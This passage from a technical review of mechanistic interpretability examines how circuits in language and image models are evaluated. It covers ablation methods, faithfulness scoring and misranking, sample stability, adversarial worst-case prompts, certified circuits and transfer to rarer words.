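They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

Miller and colleagues then retested published circuits, changing only the test method. Wang and colleagues had described their IOI circuit as a set of edges but tested it by ablating whole heads, which gave the score of 87%. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated edges at the token positions specified by the circuit, the median score was well over 100%, so the isolated circuit typically separated the two names by more than the full model does. Replacing activations with resampled values gave lower scores than replacing them with averages, although the difference was statistically significant only for whole heads. Scores also fell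 when the test did not distinguish between token positions.

The circuit's score also depended on seemingly minor details. It was higher on prompts that name the giver first than on those that name the receiver first, and it rose with the number of prompts used to compute the averages for mean ablation.

The score also changes a lot depending on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 5 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 4 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2.5 / 2.75, or 91%. Dividing for each prompt separately gives 80% and 200%, which average 140%. Wang and colleagues used the first calculation, and the second gives their circuit a much higher score.

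Scores for individual prompts varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matched the model on average partly because very high and very low scores cancelled out, but it did not match the model on many individual prompts.

The docstring circuit, from a four-layer model with no MLP layers, predicts the next parameter name in the documentation of a Python function. The original paper resampled whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the circuit did much better with averages than with resampling. Taking token positions into account lowered its score sharply, the opposite of the effect on IOI. This suggests that the model does much of the computation for this task at positions the circuit leaves out.

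In another case, resampling supplied wrong answers as well as removing information. A circuit in the language model Pythia 2.8B recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Ablating the whole model with averages reduces its accuracy to about 33%, which is chance. Resampling reduces it to 0%, because the corrupted prompt always names an athlete from a different sport. The circuit also scores 0% under resampling. The study aimed only to locate where the model recalls the sport, so this score does not refute its claim.

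### The ablation partly defines the task

Some of these disagreements arise because different ablations remove different information. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which computes the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One edge carries only the tokens' positions. Positions are the same in every input, so resampling leaves that information intact, and the circuit needs to include the edge only under zero ablation, which destroys the information.

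An earlier evaluation defined the correct circuit by zero ablation, then tested three selection methods that resample or approximate resampling. None fully recovered the circuit. When Miller and colleagues redefined the correct circuit by resampling and adapted two of the methods to work on edges, all three recovered it perfectly.

For IOI, they recommend zero ablation to researchers who want the circuit to include whatever makes the model output a name at all. Mean ablation suits those who only want to know how the model chooses between the names. A circuit that does well on one of these questions and badly on the other isn't necessarily bad.

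### Removing information and adding misinformation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways ablating a component can harm a model's output. Ablation deletes information that later components need, and it can also give those components false or contradictory information, which Li and Janson call spoofing. For example, the replacement value might make the model treat the prompt as a different one, or put later components in a state that never occurred in training. Only the harm from deletion shows how important the ablated component was.

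Replacing each component with the constant that does the least damage on the task reduces spoofing. A constant contains no information about the particular prompt, so this deletes as much information as zero or mean ablation does, and any additional harm from those methods must come from spoofing. On IOI, for the median head or MLP layer, the best constant caused 33% as much loss as the mean, 18% as much as resampling from another IOI prompt, and 11% as much as zero. Most of the importance these components appeared to have under the other methods therefore came from the values that replaced them.

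Spoofing can also make an explanation look better than it is. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention push a network's activations outside their natural range. It gives synthetic examples where this activates a normally unused pathway, which produces exactly the output the researcher predicted. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that in a real network nobody knows which successful interventions work for the right reason.

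### Context distortion

Geng and colleagues apply this concern to whole circuits. When a researcher ablates everything outside a circuit, the components inside it receive some inputs that they would not receive in the intact model, and they pass on new activations computed from those inputs. Geng and colleagues call this context distortion. A circuit may score well because it works with the replacement signals, rather than because it does what the model normally does.

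To test this, they compared circuits of the same size on 14 tasks. Four tasks have circuits that earlier researchers found in trained language models: IOI, docstrings, acronyms, and Greater-Than, where the model completes the end year of a range. The other ten come from InterpBench, a collection of small transformers trained to implement known circuits (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024). The known or previously published circuit for each task is the reference.

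Each circuit received two scores. The faithfulness score $F$ was the negative of the average KL divergence between the model's output probabilities and the circuit's on 100 validation prompts, so higher is better. The behavioural score $Q$ was how often the circuit gave the same answer as the intact model on 100 different test prompts, including when the model was wrong. For Greater-Than, $Q$ was instead how often the circuit's end year was later than the start year. The researchers computed $F$ separately under resampling, mean ablation and zero ablation, but always computed $Q$ under resampling, with activations from three other prompts for each test prompt.

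If $B$ is the circuit with the better behavioural score and $W$ the one with the worse, a pair is misranked when

$$Q(B) > Q(W) \quad \text{but} \quad F(W) > F(B).$$

Suppose one circuit gives the model's answer on 99% of test prompts, with an average divergence of 0.30, and another gives it on 97%, with an average divergence of 0.25. The usual score misranks the pair because the second circuit has the lower divergence, and a researcher who followed the score would choose the circuit that matches the model's answer 2 percentage points less often.

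### Misranking among edited circuits

In the first experiment, Geng and colleagues created circuits without using a selection method. They took each reference circuit, removed some of its components or edges at random and added the same number from outside it. The edits ranged from a single swap to replacing 75% of the circuit. They then compared the edited circuits with one another.

Under resampling, all 14 tasks had misranked pairs. The rates for the four language-model tasks ranged from 4.4% for Greater-Than to 7.8% for acronyms. Computing faithfulness with zero ablation instead raised the rate for Greater-Than to 53.4%. In those misranked pairs, the circuit with the higher score gave a correct end year 25.5 percentage points less often on average. A score unrelated to behaviour would misrank about half the pairs, so the zero-ablation score was no better than chance on this task.

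Zero ablation was not always the worst choice. In comparisons between the IOI reference circuit and its edited versions, mean ablation misranked 33.9% of pairs and zero ablation only 3.9%.

Changing the formula did not solve the problem either. Under zero ablation, KL divergence wrongly ranked the edited circuit above the Greater-Than reference in 100 of 180 comparisons, while the logit difference did so in 17. On IOI, KL divergence made 7 such errors and the logit difference made 142. Here a larger logit difference always counts as better, so a circuit can score better by producing a larger difference than the model does.

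### Misranking among automatically found circuits

In the second experiment, Geng and colleagues ran four selection methods: EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP, which learns a mask over edges. They ran each method 30 times per task, each time on a different set of 100 prompts, and took a circuit of the same size as the reference. They compared each method's circuits with one another.

On the four language-model tasks, the worse circuit had the higher faithfulness under resampling in 13.2% of pairs for Edge-SP, 15.9% for EAP, 20.6% for ACDC and 24.4% for EAP-IG. With the methods pooled, the figure was 18.0%. Scoring by logit difference or by difference in probabilities misranked a similar share of pairs (16.4% and 17.6%).

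These percentages include every misranked pair, however small the difference in behaviour. The final column below, calculated from the counts that Geng and colleagues report, includes only pairs where choosing by score would lower $Q$ by at least 5 percentage points. All rows cover the four language-model tasks.

| Circuits compared | Ablation used for the score | Misranked pairs | Misranked with a loss of 5 points or more |
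|---|---|---|---|
| Edited | Resampling | 5.7% | 0.7% |
| Edited | Mean | 15.5% | 5.9% |
| Edited | Zero | 32.1% | 21.0% |
| Found by selection methods | Resampling | 18.0% | 0.7% |
| Found by selection methods | Mean | 27.6% | 2.6% |
| Found by selection methods | Zero | 41.2% | 9.5% |

Under resampling, misranking is common, but the loss is usually small. Among automatically found circuits, the median loss was 0.67 points. Each test used 100 prompts with three sets of replacement activations, or 300 runs, so on a task with one answer per prompt, 0.67 points is a difference of two answers. Some of these pairs might switch order on another 100 test prompts. Geng and colleagues set no minimum difference in these two experiments.

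This also helps explain why EAP-IG had the highest misranking rate. Its circuits averaged 98.1% agreement on IOI and 99.7% accuracy on Greater-Than, which leaves little difference between them for any score to detect. A high rate may therefore mean a method's circuits are all about equally good.

The totals also include pairs with identical behavioural scores, which cannot be misranked, and this lowers the rates somewhat. Excluding these pairs raises the pooled resampling rate from 18.0% to about 21%.

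### Restoring the missing signals

Geng and colleagues then tested whether context distortion was responsible. They selected 100 misranked pairs in which the loss was at least 0.5 points and the faithfulness score favoured the worse circuit on both the validation and the test prompts. For each pair, they kept the circuits the same but replaced some of the ablated signals with the signals the intact model produces on the same prompt. If distortion had caused the error, partly undoing it should make the score favour the better circuit.

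The researchers grouped the ablated connections by the component that receives them. They tried ten random selections of groups at each of five sizes, from 80% of the groups down to 5%. They counted a repair only if the same selection corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts.

They found a repair for 96 of the 100 pairs, including 49 of the 50 that came from resampling. In 60 cases, it was enough to restore about 5% of the groups, typically 17 connections into a single component. So even activations from real prompts can disrupt a circuit when they come from the wrong prompt.

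The experiment shows that the replacement signals affect which circuit scores higher, but it is weaker evidence that they are the main reason for misranking. Each pair had up to 50 chances to be repaired, and Geng and colleagues ran no matched random controls and did not report how often the same procedure would reverse a correct ranking. If two scores are close, many small changes might reverse their order. Restoration is not an alternative way to score circuits, because the restored signals can contain information that the circuit would never have computed.

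### Is the "worse" circuit really worse?

The behavioural score doesn't show what happens inside the intact model. Like the usual score, it comes from running the circuit with resampled signals, so a circuit counts as better if it does better in that one distorted context. Geng and colleagues acknowledge this, and claim only that the usual score fails to identify the circuit with the better behaviour, not that it fails to identify the true mechanism.

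Mean- and zero-ablation scores may differ from agreement under resampling because the tests involve different tasks, as with the transformer that counts the letter x. The 53.4% for Greater-Than shows that a zero-ablation score is a poor guide to behaviour under resampling, but it doesn't show which ablation better reflects the model.

The resampling results avoid that problem, but they are harder to attribute to context distortion. With resampling, missing signals are replaced in the same way for both scores, so both have the same kind of distortion. The scores then differ only in their prompts and formula, and KL divergence and agreement can conflict for legitimate reasons.

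Suppose the model gives Mary a probability of 51% and John 49%. A circuit that gives them 49% and 51% has a divergence of 0.0008 but the wrong answer. A circuit that gives them 95% and 5% has the right answer but a divergence of 0.80. Scoring by agreement with the model's answer ranks the second circuit higher, although the first is much closer to the model's nearly even split. Geng and colleagues accept that small changes can flip an answer when the probabilities are this close, but ask whether the losses are large enough to matter.

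Several facts suggest that the losses are real. The circuits in each pair are the same size, so the worse one does not lose because it is smaller. Some losses are also far too large to be near-ties. On one InterpBench task, edited circuits that beat the reference under zero ablation agreed with the model 61 points less often than the reference did, on average. Finally, the behavioural score falls as more of the reference's edges are replaced. On IOI, it drops from 99% to 66% with a fifth of the edges replaced, and to 48% with three quarters replaced.

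The reference circuits score at least 97% on all ten InterpBench tasks, 99% on IOI and 99.7% on Greater-Than, which suggests that good circuits get high behavioural scores. But the reference circuits score only 87.7% on acronyms and 34% on docstrings. The low docstring score is expected, given the earlier finding that this circuit does much worse when researchers resample edges than when they use averages.

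High agreement under resampling is partly built into the InterpBench transformers, because Gupta and colleagues trained them until resampling a component outside the circuit no longer changed the output. Such a component can still contribute a constant signal. Zero ablation removes that signal, which may account for some of the largest losses in the InterpBench results.

### Choosing between selection methods

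Geng and colleagues compared circuits found by the same method, so they did not measure how often faithfulness puts two methods in the wrong order. But the differences between methods were often much larger than the typical loss from misranking. These are the average behavioural scores of each method's circuits:

| Task | EAP | EAP-IG | ACDC | Edge-SP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 90.5% | 98.1% | 94.7% | 85.6% |
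| Greater-Than | 95.8% | 99.7% | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| Docstrings | 27.9% | 34.5% | 36.0% | 37.2% |
| Acronyms | 84.3% | 83.0% | 85.5% | 33.1% |

Edge-SP ranks first on two tasks and last on the other two, trailing by about 50 points on acronyms. Choosing a method based on its results on one task therefore risks a much larger loss than choosing the wrong circuit from a single method's output under resampling.

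Large differences in faithfulness under resampling are probably still informative, since serious misrankings made up less than 1% of pairs. Small differences are not a good reason to choose one method over another. The same applies to the CPR and CMD scores, which combine faithfulness over a range of circuit sizes.

It helps to choose an ablation that fits the question, then check whether the methods rank the same under a different one. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* does this by repeating its main zero-ablation experiments with averages in place of zeros. Researchers can also report how often each circuit gives the model's answer on held-out prompts, using enough prompts to tell similar circuits apart. Adding more faithfulness formulas is less useful, because they can all be wrong together. KL divergence, the logit difference and the difference in probabilities all favoured the worse circuit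 in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons of automatically found circuits on the language-model tasks.

Scores that rely on the same prompt pairs will all fail to detect certain omissions. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) notes that patching misses components whose activations differ between pairs but not within a pair. In a Greater-Than pair, for example, the start year might be 1973 in the clean prompt and 1901 in the corrupted one. A component that only detects the century has the same activation in both, so patching it changes nothing even if the model's output depends on it.

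A researcher who wants to use a circuit for another purpose, such as deciding which parts of a model to delete, should test it for that purpose. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which describes a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, compared circuits' faithfulness under patching with how much performance survived when the selected parts guided pruning. More faithful circuits preserved more performance on some tasks and less on others. In the clearest case, they preserved less.

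## How much does the result depend on which examples were used?

A researcher usually runs a selection method once, on one sample of prompts, and reports the circuit it returns. Another sample of prompts with the same task and wording would give slightly different attribution scores, which could change which edges score above the cut-off. Even if every sample gave the same circuit, that circuit could score well on average and still fail on some such prompts.

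### Measuring overlap

Bootstrap resampling is a standard way to estimate how much a result depends on the sample. Suppose a dataset has five prompts, A to E. The researcher draws five at random, putting each one back before drawing the next, and might get A, A, C, D and E. They then repeat the whole circuit selection on this new set. Doing this 100 times gives 100 circuits, and the differences between them show how sensitive the circuit selection is to the mix of prompts.

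The usual measure of how similar two circuits are is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of edges in both circuits by the number in at least one:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If two circuits have ten edges each and share six, together they contain 14 distinct edges, so the index is 6/14, or 0.43. The index also falls when circuits differ in size. A ten-edge circuit that lies entirely inside a 20-edge circuit scores only 0.5.

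Overlap between circuits can be moderate and still far above chance. *Circuit Condensation* (2026), a study of extra training that concentrates a behaviour in a smaller circuit, compared circuits from runs with different random seeds. For IOI, the median overlap was 0.53, 205 times the expected overlap of two random subsets of the same sizes. Typically, 93% of the smaller circuit's edges also appeared in the larger one.

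### How much circuits vary between samples

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) measured this variation for EAP-IG, which averages gradients between the corrupted and clean prompts. The models were GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version, and the tasks were IOI, subject-verb agreement and Greater-Than.

They ran the selection on 100 bootstrap samples, and separately on new datasets from the same kind of source. The error in this table is the share of prompts on which the circuit's output differs from the full model's:

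| Task and model | Overlap, bootstrap | Error, bootstrap | Overlap, new datasets | Error, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 11% | 0.88 | 3% |
| IOI, Llama | 0.39 | 66% | 0.86 | 15% |
| IOI, Llama Instruct | 0.34 | 69% | 0.76 | 22% |
| Greater-Than, Llama | 0.42 | 21% | 0.74 | 24% |
| Greater-Than, Llama Instruct | 0.33 | 21% | 0.51 | 18% |
| Agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 8% | 1.00 | 6% |
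| Agreement, Llama | 0.66 | 80% | 0.80 | 77% |
| Agreement, Llama Instruct | 0.69 | 75% | 0.77 | 74% |

The average overlap was 0.56 for bootstrap samples and 0.79 for new datasets. Rewording the prompts gave 0.80, but that average leaves out subject-verb agreement, which had no reworded prompts. Without that task, the averages were 0.43 for bootstrap samples and 0.75 for new datasets.

Bootstrap samples gave more varied circuits than new datasets did, which is odd because they reuse the prompts of a single dataset. Méloux and colleagues take this as a sign that the general mechanism is somewhat more robust to changes in meaning than to sampling noise. But on IOI in Llama, the error also fell from 66% with bootstrap samples to 15% with new datasets, and new prompts of the same kind shouldn't reduce it that much. The two experiments probably differed in some other way, such as the number of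 prompts.

The circuits were also very small. With the default settings, EAP-IG kept 20 edges for IOI in GPT-2 small, seven for IOI in each Llama model, and one for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small. Perfect overlap is less impressive when the circuit has only one edge, and replacing two edges of a seven-edge circuit is enough to lower the overlap to 0.56. A circuit that disagrees with the model on two thirds of prompts is also a poor explanation, even if every sample produces it. The result for IOI in GPT-2 small is more informative because those circuits matched the model on 89% of prompts, and their overlap still averaged only 0.67.

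### Where the variation comes from

Part of the variation between examples comes from the model itself. Méloux and colleagues used patching to measure every edge's effect exactly for IOI in GPT-2 small, and found that the standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its mean. An edge with an average effect of 1 would therefore often have an effect of 0.5 or 1.5 on a particular prompt. The relative variation was larger with EAP, which estimates these effects from a single gradient, and the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

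Averaging over many prompts reduces this noise. If the standard deviation of an edge's score equals its mean, the average over 100 independent prompts has a standard error of 10% of the mean. That is precise enough to identify the strongest edges, but whether an edge with a score close to the cut-off is included in the circuit can still depend on which prompts were used. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) found that in image models, the overlap between repeated runs rose steadily as the number of images used for selection increased from 8 to 128.

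Mixing different kinds of prompt may add to the variation. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* reports that different sentence templates activate distinct circuits, so a sample with more of one template could produce a different average. The researchers therefore analysed each template separately. They drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and found that a method called CEAP gave more consistent circuits than EAP-IG, with comparable faithfulness. Some of the instability therefore comes from the selection method rather than the model.

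The result also depends on the researcher's settings. For the Greater-Than task in Llama Instruct, Méloux and colleagues kept the data fixed and changed how they combined scores and which replacement values they used. One setting gave a circuit of 28 edges and another gave one of 10. The two circuits shared three edges, an overlap of 0.086, but had similar errors of 19% and 20%.

### Different edges, similar behaviour

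That last result shows why low overlap doesn't necessarily mean that a circuit's behaviour is unpredictable. The EAP-IG circuits that Geng and colleagues found from different samples of IOI prompts nearly always gave the model's answer. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found circuits for rare and common tokens that were interchangeable despite an overlap as low as 0.37. *CircuitKIT*, by contrast, reports high overlap across random seeds.

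*CircuitSteer* (2026) used circuits in the language model Gemma-2-2B to work out adjustments to its activations that reduce unwanted behaviour, such as flattering the user. When the researchers redrew the examples, the circuits' overlap was between 0.58 and 0.77, but the unwanted behaviour fell by almost the same amount. The method averages over all the features in a circuit, so replacing a few edges makes little difference.

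Which of several similar circuits a researcher finds may not matter for predicting outputs, but it matters much more for claims about mechanism. If half the edges change with the sample, an explanation of what each edge does depends partly on which examples were used.

### Prompts on which a circuit fails

An average can look good because failures are rare. On the IOI task, for example, a circuit that always picked the right name would agree with GPT-2 small on almost every prompt but reproduce none of its mistakes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) therefore scores agreement separately on prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong.

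In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso searched directly for the prompts on which circuits perform worst. They tested the published circuits for IOI, docstrings and Greater-Than. For each task, they paired each of 1,000 clean prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted ones, giving a million pairs. They then ran the circuit on each pair with resampling ablation and measured the KL divergence from the full model's output.

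This pairing was much freer than the one in the original studies. In the original IOI data, the clean and corrupted prompts had the same place and object and differed only in the names. Here, a sentence about a necklace in a restaurant could receive activations from one about a drink in a garden. As a check, the researchers also tested a million pairs matched in the original way. Lower values mean a closer match to the model:

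| Circuit | Mean, free pairing | Maximum, free pairing | Mean, original pairing | Maximum, original pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Greater-Than | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

If the model is certain of its answer, a divergence of 0.59 means that the circuit gives that answer a probability of 55%. At 5.15 the probability is 0.6%, and at 8.83 it is about 1 in 7,000. With free pairing, the IOI circuit's predictions are therefore far from the model's even on average. With the original pairing, the circuit does reasonably well on most prompts but fails badly on a few, with a divergence above 2.49 on 1% of the matched pairs.

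Whether free pairing is a fair test depends on what the circuit is supposed to explain. As uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso point out, no step in the published account of IOI involves the place or the object, so changing them shouldn't matter. But free pairing also removes information about the sentence's content that the original test deliberately kept, and a circuit for choosing between names was never meant to supply that information. The original pairing is a better test of what the circuit's discoverers claimed, while free pairing tests a more ambitious claim.

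### Kisses, necklaces and files

The worst IOI pair had the clean prompt "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The model's top answer was "Tiffany", but the circuit's was "them". Six of the ten worst pairs involved a kiss or a necklace, so the researchers suggested that some components outside the circuit become active only in romantic contexts.

The top ten alone is weak evidence for this. The four pairs with a kiss all share one clean prompt, about Erica and Justin, with different corrupted prompts, and four others are about basketballs. The dataset also has only eight objects. But when the researchers grouped all the pairs by object, kisses and necklaces did especially badly at the highest percentiles. Some other objects and combinations of object and place also did poorly.

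Romantic objects were still common among the worst cases with the original pairing. Four of the ten worst prompts involved a kiss, three a necklace and one a ring. In all ten, the circuit's top answer was the giver's name, as in "Jacob gave a necklace to Jacob". The researchers did not identify any components that cause these failures, so their explanation is still a guess.

For docstrings, the corrupted prompt was often the problem. Seven of the ten worst pairs used the same corrupted prompt, a function with parameters including "file", "filename" and "files". The circuit usually answered "file", which did not appear in the clean prompt. Components outside the circuit must therefore carry information about parameter names that strongly affects the answer. With the original pairing, the circuit more often named a parameter that the documentation had already described.

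The Greater-Than circuit did much better. With free pairing, its top answer matched the model's in all ten of its worst cases. The largest divergences came from pairing start years such as 1694, which leave only a few valid end years, with corrupted prompts such as 1601, which allow almost any. With the original pairing, the circuit's top answer sometimes differed from the model's, but it was valid in all ten of the worst cases.

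### How many prompts are enough?

No sample can reveal the worst possible prompt, but it can limit how common bad prompts are. To do this, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso estimate an upper bound on a percentile of the divergence. They sort $n$ independent results from lowest to highest and, to be safe, read off the value slightly above the percentile $p$ they want, with a margin of $\epsilon$. The probability that this value $\hat{x}_p$ is at least as high as the true percentile $x_p$ is

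$$\Pr(\hat{x}_p \ge x_p) = F\big(\lceil (p+\epsilon)\,n \rceil - 1;\; n, p\big)$$

where $F(k; n, p)$ is the binomial probability of at most $k$ successes in $n$ trials that each succeed with probability $p$.

Their table gives a sample size of 1,282 pairs for the 95th percentile with a margin of 1 percentage point and 95% confidence. The researcher takes the 1,231st lowest divergence. This value is below the true 95th percentile only if at least 1,231 of the 1,282 pairs come from the 95% of the distribution with the lowest divergence. The expected number is 1,218, and the chance of reaching 1,231 is just under 5%.

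The researcher can then claim with 95% confidence that the circuit does worse than this value on at most 5% of pairs. The bound doesn't limit how badly the circuit does on those pairs, and it applies only to pairs from the same distribution.

Each clean prompt appears in 1,000 of the million freely combined pairs, so the pairs are not a million independent results. Cautiously treating them as only 1,000 results gives a confidence of about 92% for the same percentile and margin.

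### When every input fits several circuits

For very small problems, a researcher can test every possible input, but even this may not settle which circuit is right. XOR, for example, takes two values, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. It has only four possible inputs.

In an earlier paper, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and other colleagues trained a small network on XOR and ran every possible circuit inside it as a separate network. They found 85 different circuits that always gave the right answer. On average, each could be read as an arrangement of logic gates in 535.8 different ways. More examples of the same kind can't help to choose between the circuits, because XOR has only four possible inputs and every one of these circuits gets all four right.

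A later replication tested such circuits on other inputs. The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of two neurons each, adding a little random noise to the inputs. Several circuits were again perfect on the four ideal inputs. With more noise, their outputs began to differ from the full network's, but the best two circuits remained hard to tell apart. Multiplying an input by ten, so that (0,1) became (0,10), did not clearly distinguish these two either.

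When the researchers trained the network without noise, the circuits behaved very differently away from the four ideal inputs. One circuit performed better on noisy inputs and another on larger numbers, so neither was better overall. On noisy inputs, some circuits gave the right answer more often than the full network. Training on four exact points hardly constrains what a network does between and beyond them, and constrains its parts even less.

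Language models have far more possible inputs than XOR, and testing on more inputs can rule out some circuits that would pass a smaller test. But language models also contain far more candidate circuits, so a circuit that matches the model on every available prompt may still differ from it on other prompts.

### Keeping only the stable components

One remedy for unstable selection is to run it many times and discard whatever keeps changing. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, turn this idea into a method with a mathematical guarantee:

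1. Make 1,000 random subsamples of the dataset by deleting each example with a fixed probability.
2. Run an ordinary selection method on each subsample.
3. Count how often each component is selected.
4. Keep components selected in nearly every run, reject those left out of nearly every run, and abstain on the rest.

The final circuit contains only the components in the "keep" group. For image models, Anani and colleagues deleted each image with 60% probability and required agreement in more than 95% of runs, with a statistical correction for the finite number of runs.

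The guarantee follows from how rarely any one example is present. If each image is missing from 60% of subsamples, replacing one image can affect at most the other 40%. A component with 95% of the votes would keep at least 55%, which is still a majority. In general, the majority survives $r$ edits, where an edit means adding, removing or replacing one example, as long as

$$\tau - (1 - p^r) \ge 0.5$$

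Here $\tau$ is the required share of votes and $p$ is the deletion probability. With $\tau = 0.95$ and $p = 0.6$, two edits could leave a component with only 31% of the votes, so the certificate covers one edit.

For circuits in GPT-2 small, the certificates covered between 8 and 59 edits. The largest came from deleting each prompt with 99% probability. With 100 prompts per task, the average subsample contained one prompt, and about 37% of subsamples would have contained none. The certificate for 59 edits is therefore weaker than it sounds, because it describes a selection process that usually uses at most one prompt.

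### Accuracy on shifted images

Anani and colleagues selected a separate circuit for each of 100 classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using 50 images per class. They then tested the circuits on other image collections without selecting again. These are some of the results for ResNet-101, an image classifier:

| Test images | Full model | Ordinary circuits | Certified circuits |
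|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, the images used for selection | 78% | 83% | 95% |
| Blurred images | 57% | 72% | 92% |
| Objects in unusual settings and poses | 20% | 73% | 93% |
| Natural images chosen to fool classifiers | 7% | 60% | 94% |

The certified circuits were also smaller, containing 27% to 42% of the network's channels, compared with 40% to 70% for the ordinary ones. Averaging over many runs explains only part of the improvement. Circuits made of every component selected in more than half of the same 1,000 runs were more accurate than ordinary circuits but much less accurate than certified ones. In a vision transformer, however, the accuracy of certified and ordinary circuits differed by at most about 2 percentage points.

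These accuracies don't measure faithfulness. A circuit that scores 94% on images where the full model scores 7% is not reproducing the model's behaviour. The test also runs each circuit only on images of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that output "crocodile" for every image would score 100%. The results show that the certified circuits favour their class even on difficult images, but not that they can distinguish it from other classes. Anani and colleagues also report the best accuracy over a range of circuit sizes for each test set, which inflates the scores of both kinds of circuit.

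On language tasks, certified and ordinary circuits were almost equally accurate. The largest difference was on a harder version of IOI that added distracting clauses to the test prompts. There, the certified circuit scored 91%, the ordinary circuit 85% and the full model 79%.

### What the certificate leaves out

The certificate covers which components the method selects, not what the circuit outputs, and it holds only for a few edits to the original dataset. In the image experiments it covers one edit, and replacing all 50 photographs with drawings would be 50 edits. The results on shifted images are therefore separate evidence, outside the guarantee.

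According to the paper's theorem, a certified component stays certified within the permitted number of edits, but the proof shows only that it keeps a majority of votes. In the image example, a component's share could fall from 95% to 55%, and the method would then abstain and leave it out. A single edit could therefore change the circuit, although no component could switch from "keep" to "reject".

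An edge's stability across settings is a weak guide to its importance. *CIRCUS* (2026) runs a selection method under 25 configurations and keeps only the 625 edges (2.5%) that appear in all of them. Their average estimated influence was about 70 times that of edges that appeared only once. But the rank correlation between an edge's stability and the measured effect of ablating it was 0.29.

Resampling also cannot remove a bias that all the examples share. In the circuit for digital watches, Anani and colleagues found that many of the neurons their method abstained on responded to hands and wrists, while the neurons it kept responded to watch faces. The method could separate them because hands and wrists influenced the selection more in some subsamples than in others. If every photograph had shown a watch on a wrist, the method could have certified the wrist neurons too.

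## Does a circuit still work when the inputs change form?

Selecting a circuit on a fresh sample of prompts often changes its edges but has little effect on its behaviour. But fresh samples keep the same templates, so they don't test what happens when the words are rarer, a second name is repeated, or a list has eight items instead of two. The certified image circuits did well on shifted photographs, but that test didn't measure faithfulness. Three studies of language models test circuits on changed prompts more directly, and their results at first seem to conflict on how well circuits transfer.

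### Rarer words

The smallest change is to keep the template and use different words. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* does this with a copying task. Each prompt consists of five random words, a target word, ten unrelated words and the first five words again, and the model should predict the target next. Copying doesn't depend on what the words mean, so the researchers could use rare or common words without changing the task.

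They sorted words into four bands by how often each occurs in the Pythia models' training text. A fifth set drew on all four bands in proportion to frequency. For each set, they ran ACDC, the greedy pruning algorithm, on three separate samples of prompts in each of five Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 1.4 billion weights. Each of the 75 resulting circuits outperformed 100 random sets of edges of the same size.

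In the four larger models, the circuits for rare words were bigger than those for common words. In all five models, circuits from the same frequency band shared more edges than circuits from different bands. Taken alone, these results might suggest that the models process rare and common words differently, but the difference in overlap was tiny. In the largest model, the average overlap was 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands, so rerunning the search on the same band changed the circuit almost as much as switching to another band.

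Accuracy hardly depended on the band either. Circuits in the largest model gave the right word on 88% of prompts from their own set and 86% from the other sets. The difference was 2 or 3 percentage points in every model.

These averages combine two directions of transfer that gave different results. In the largest model, circuits for the two rarer bands scored 92% on the two more common bands, but circuits for the more common bands scored only 72% on the rarer ones. The researchers attribute this to the circuits for rarer bands being bigger and containing most of the edges in the smaller circuits. They repeated the experiment on subject-verb agreement, where the circuits for rare words were not consistently bigger, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

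To find which edges matter, they counted how many of the five sets each edge was selected for. The edges common to all five sets connect most of the heads known to do the copying. Previous token heads record which word came before each word, and induction heads use this record to find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it. But the edges common to all five sets gave the right word on only about 12% of prompts in the largest model when used alone. Adding the edges selected for three or four of the sets closed at least 99% of the gap to the full circuits in every model above 70 million weights. The circuits therefore get nearly all their performance from edges that most sets share, even though few edges appear in every circuit.

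Another of the study's tests probably repeats the comparison between 88% and 86%, and so is not separate evidence. The researchers report adding the edges found for only one set to the edges common to all five. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 0.756 on that set and by 0.733 on the others, which would suggest that even these edges are useful for any words. But 0.756 is also the entire gap in accuracy between the common edges and the full circuits, and the gain matches the gap in all five models. The researchers report elsewhere that single-set edges do almost nothing to close this gap, so they probably added every circuit edge outside the common ones, including edges that other sets share.

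Two circuits can be similarly accurate but fail on different prompts. In the four larger models, pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 78% to 93% of prompts. Two circuits with unrelated errors would match on about 79% of prompts if each were right 88% of the time, and on 92% if each were right 96% of the time, so the errors may be largely unrelated. One circuit can replace another for predicting how often the model copies correctly, but perhaps not for predicting which prompts it gets wrong.

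### Keeping edges or whole components

These accuracies come from edge-level evaluation, which keeps only the connections in the circuit. Suppose a circuit includes the edge from head A to head B but not the one from A to head C. In edge-level evaluation, B receives A's real output and C receives a replacement. In source-level evaluation, a component keeps all its outgoing connections if at least one of them is in the circuit, so B and C both receive A's real output.

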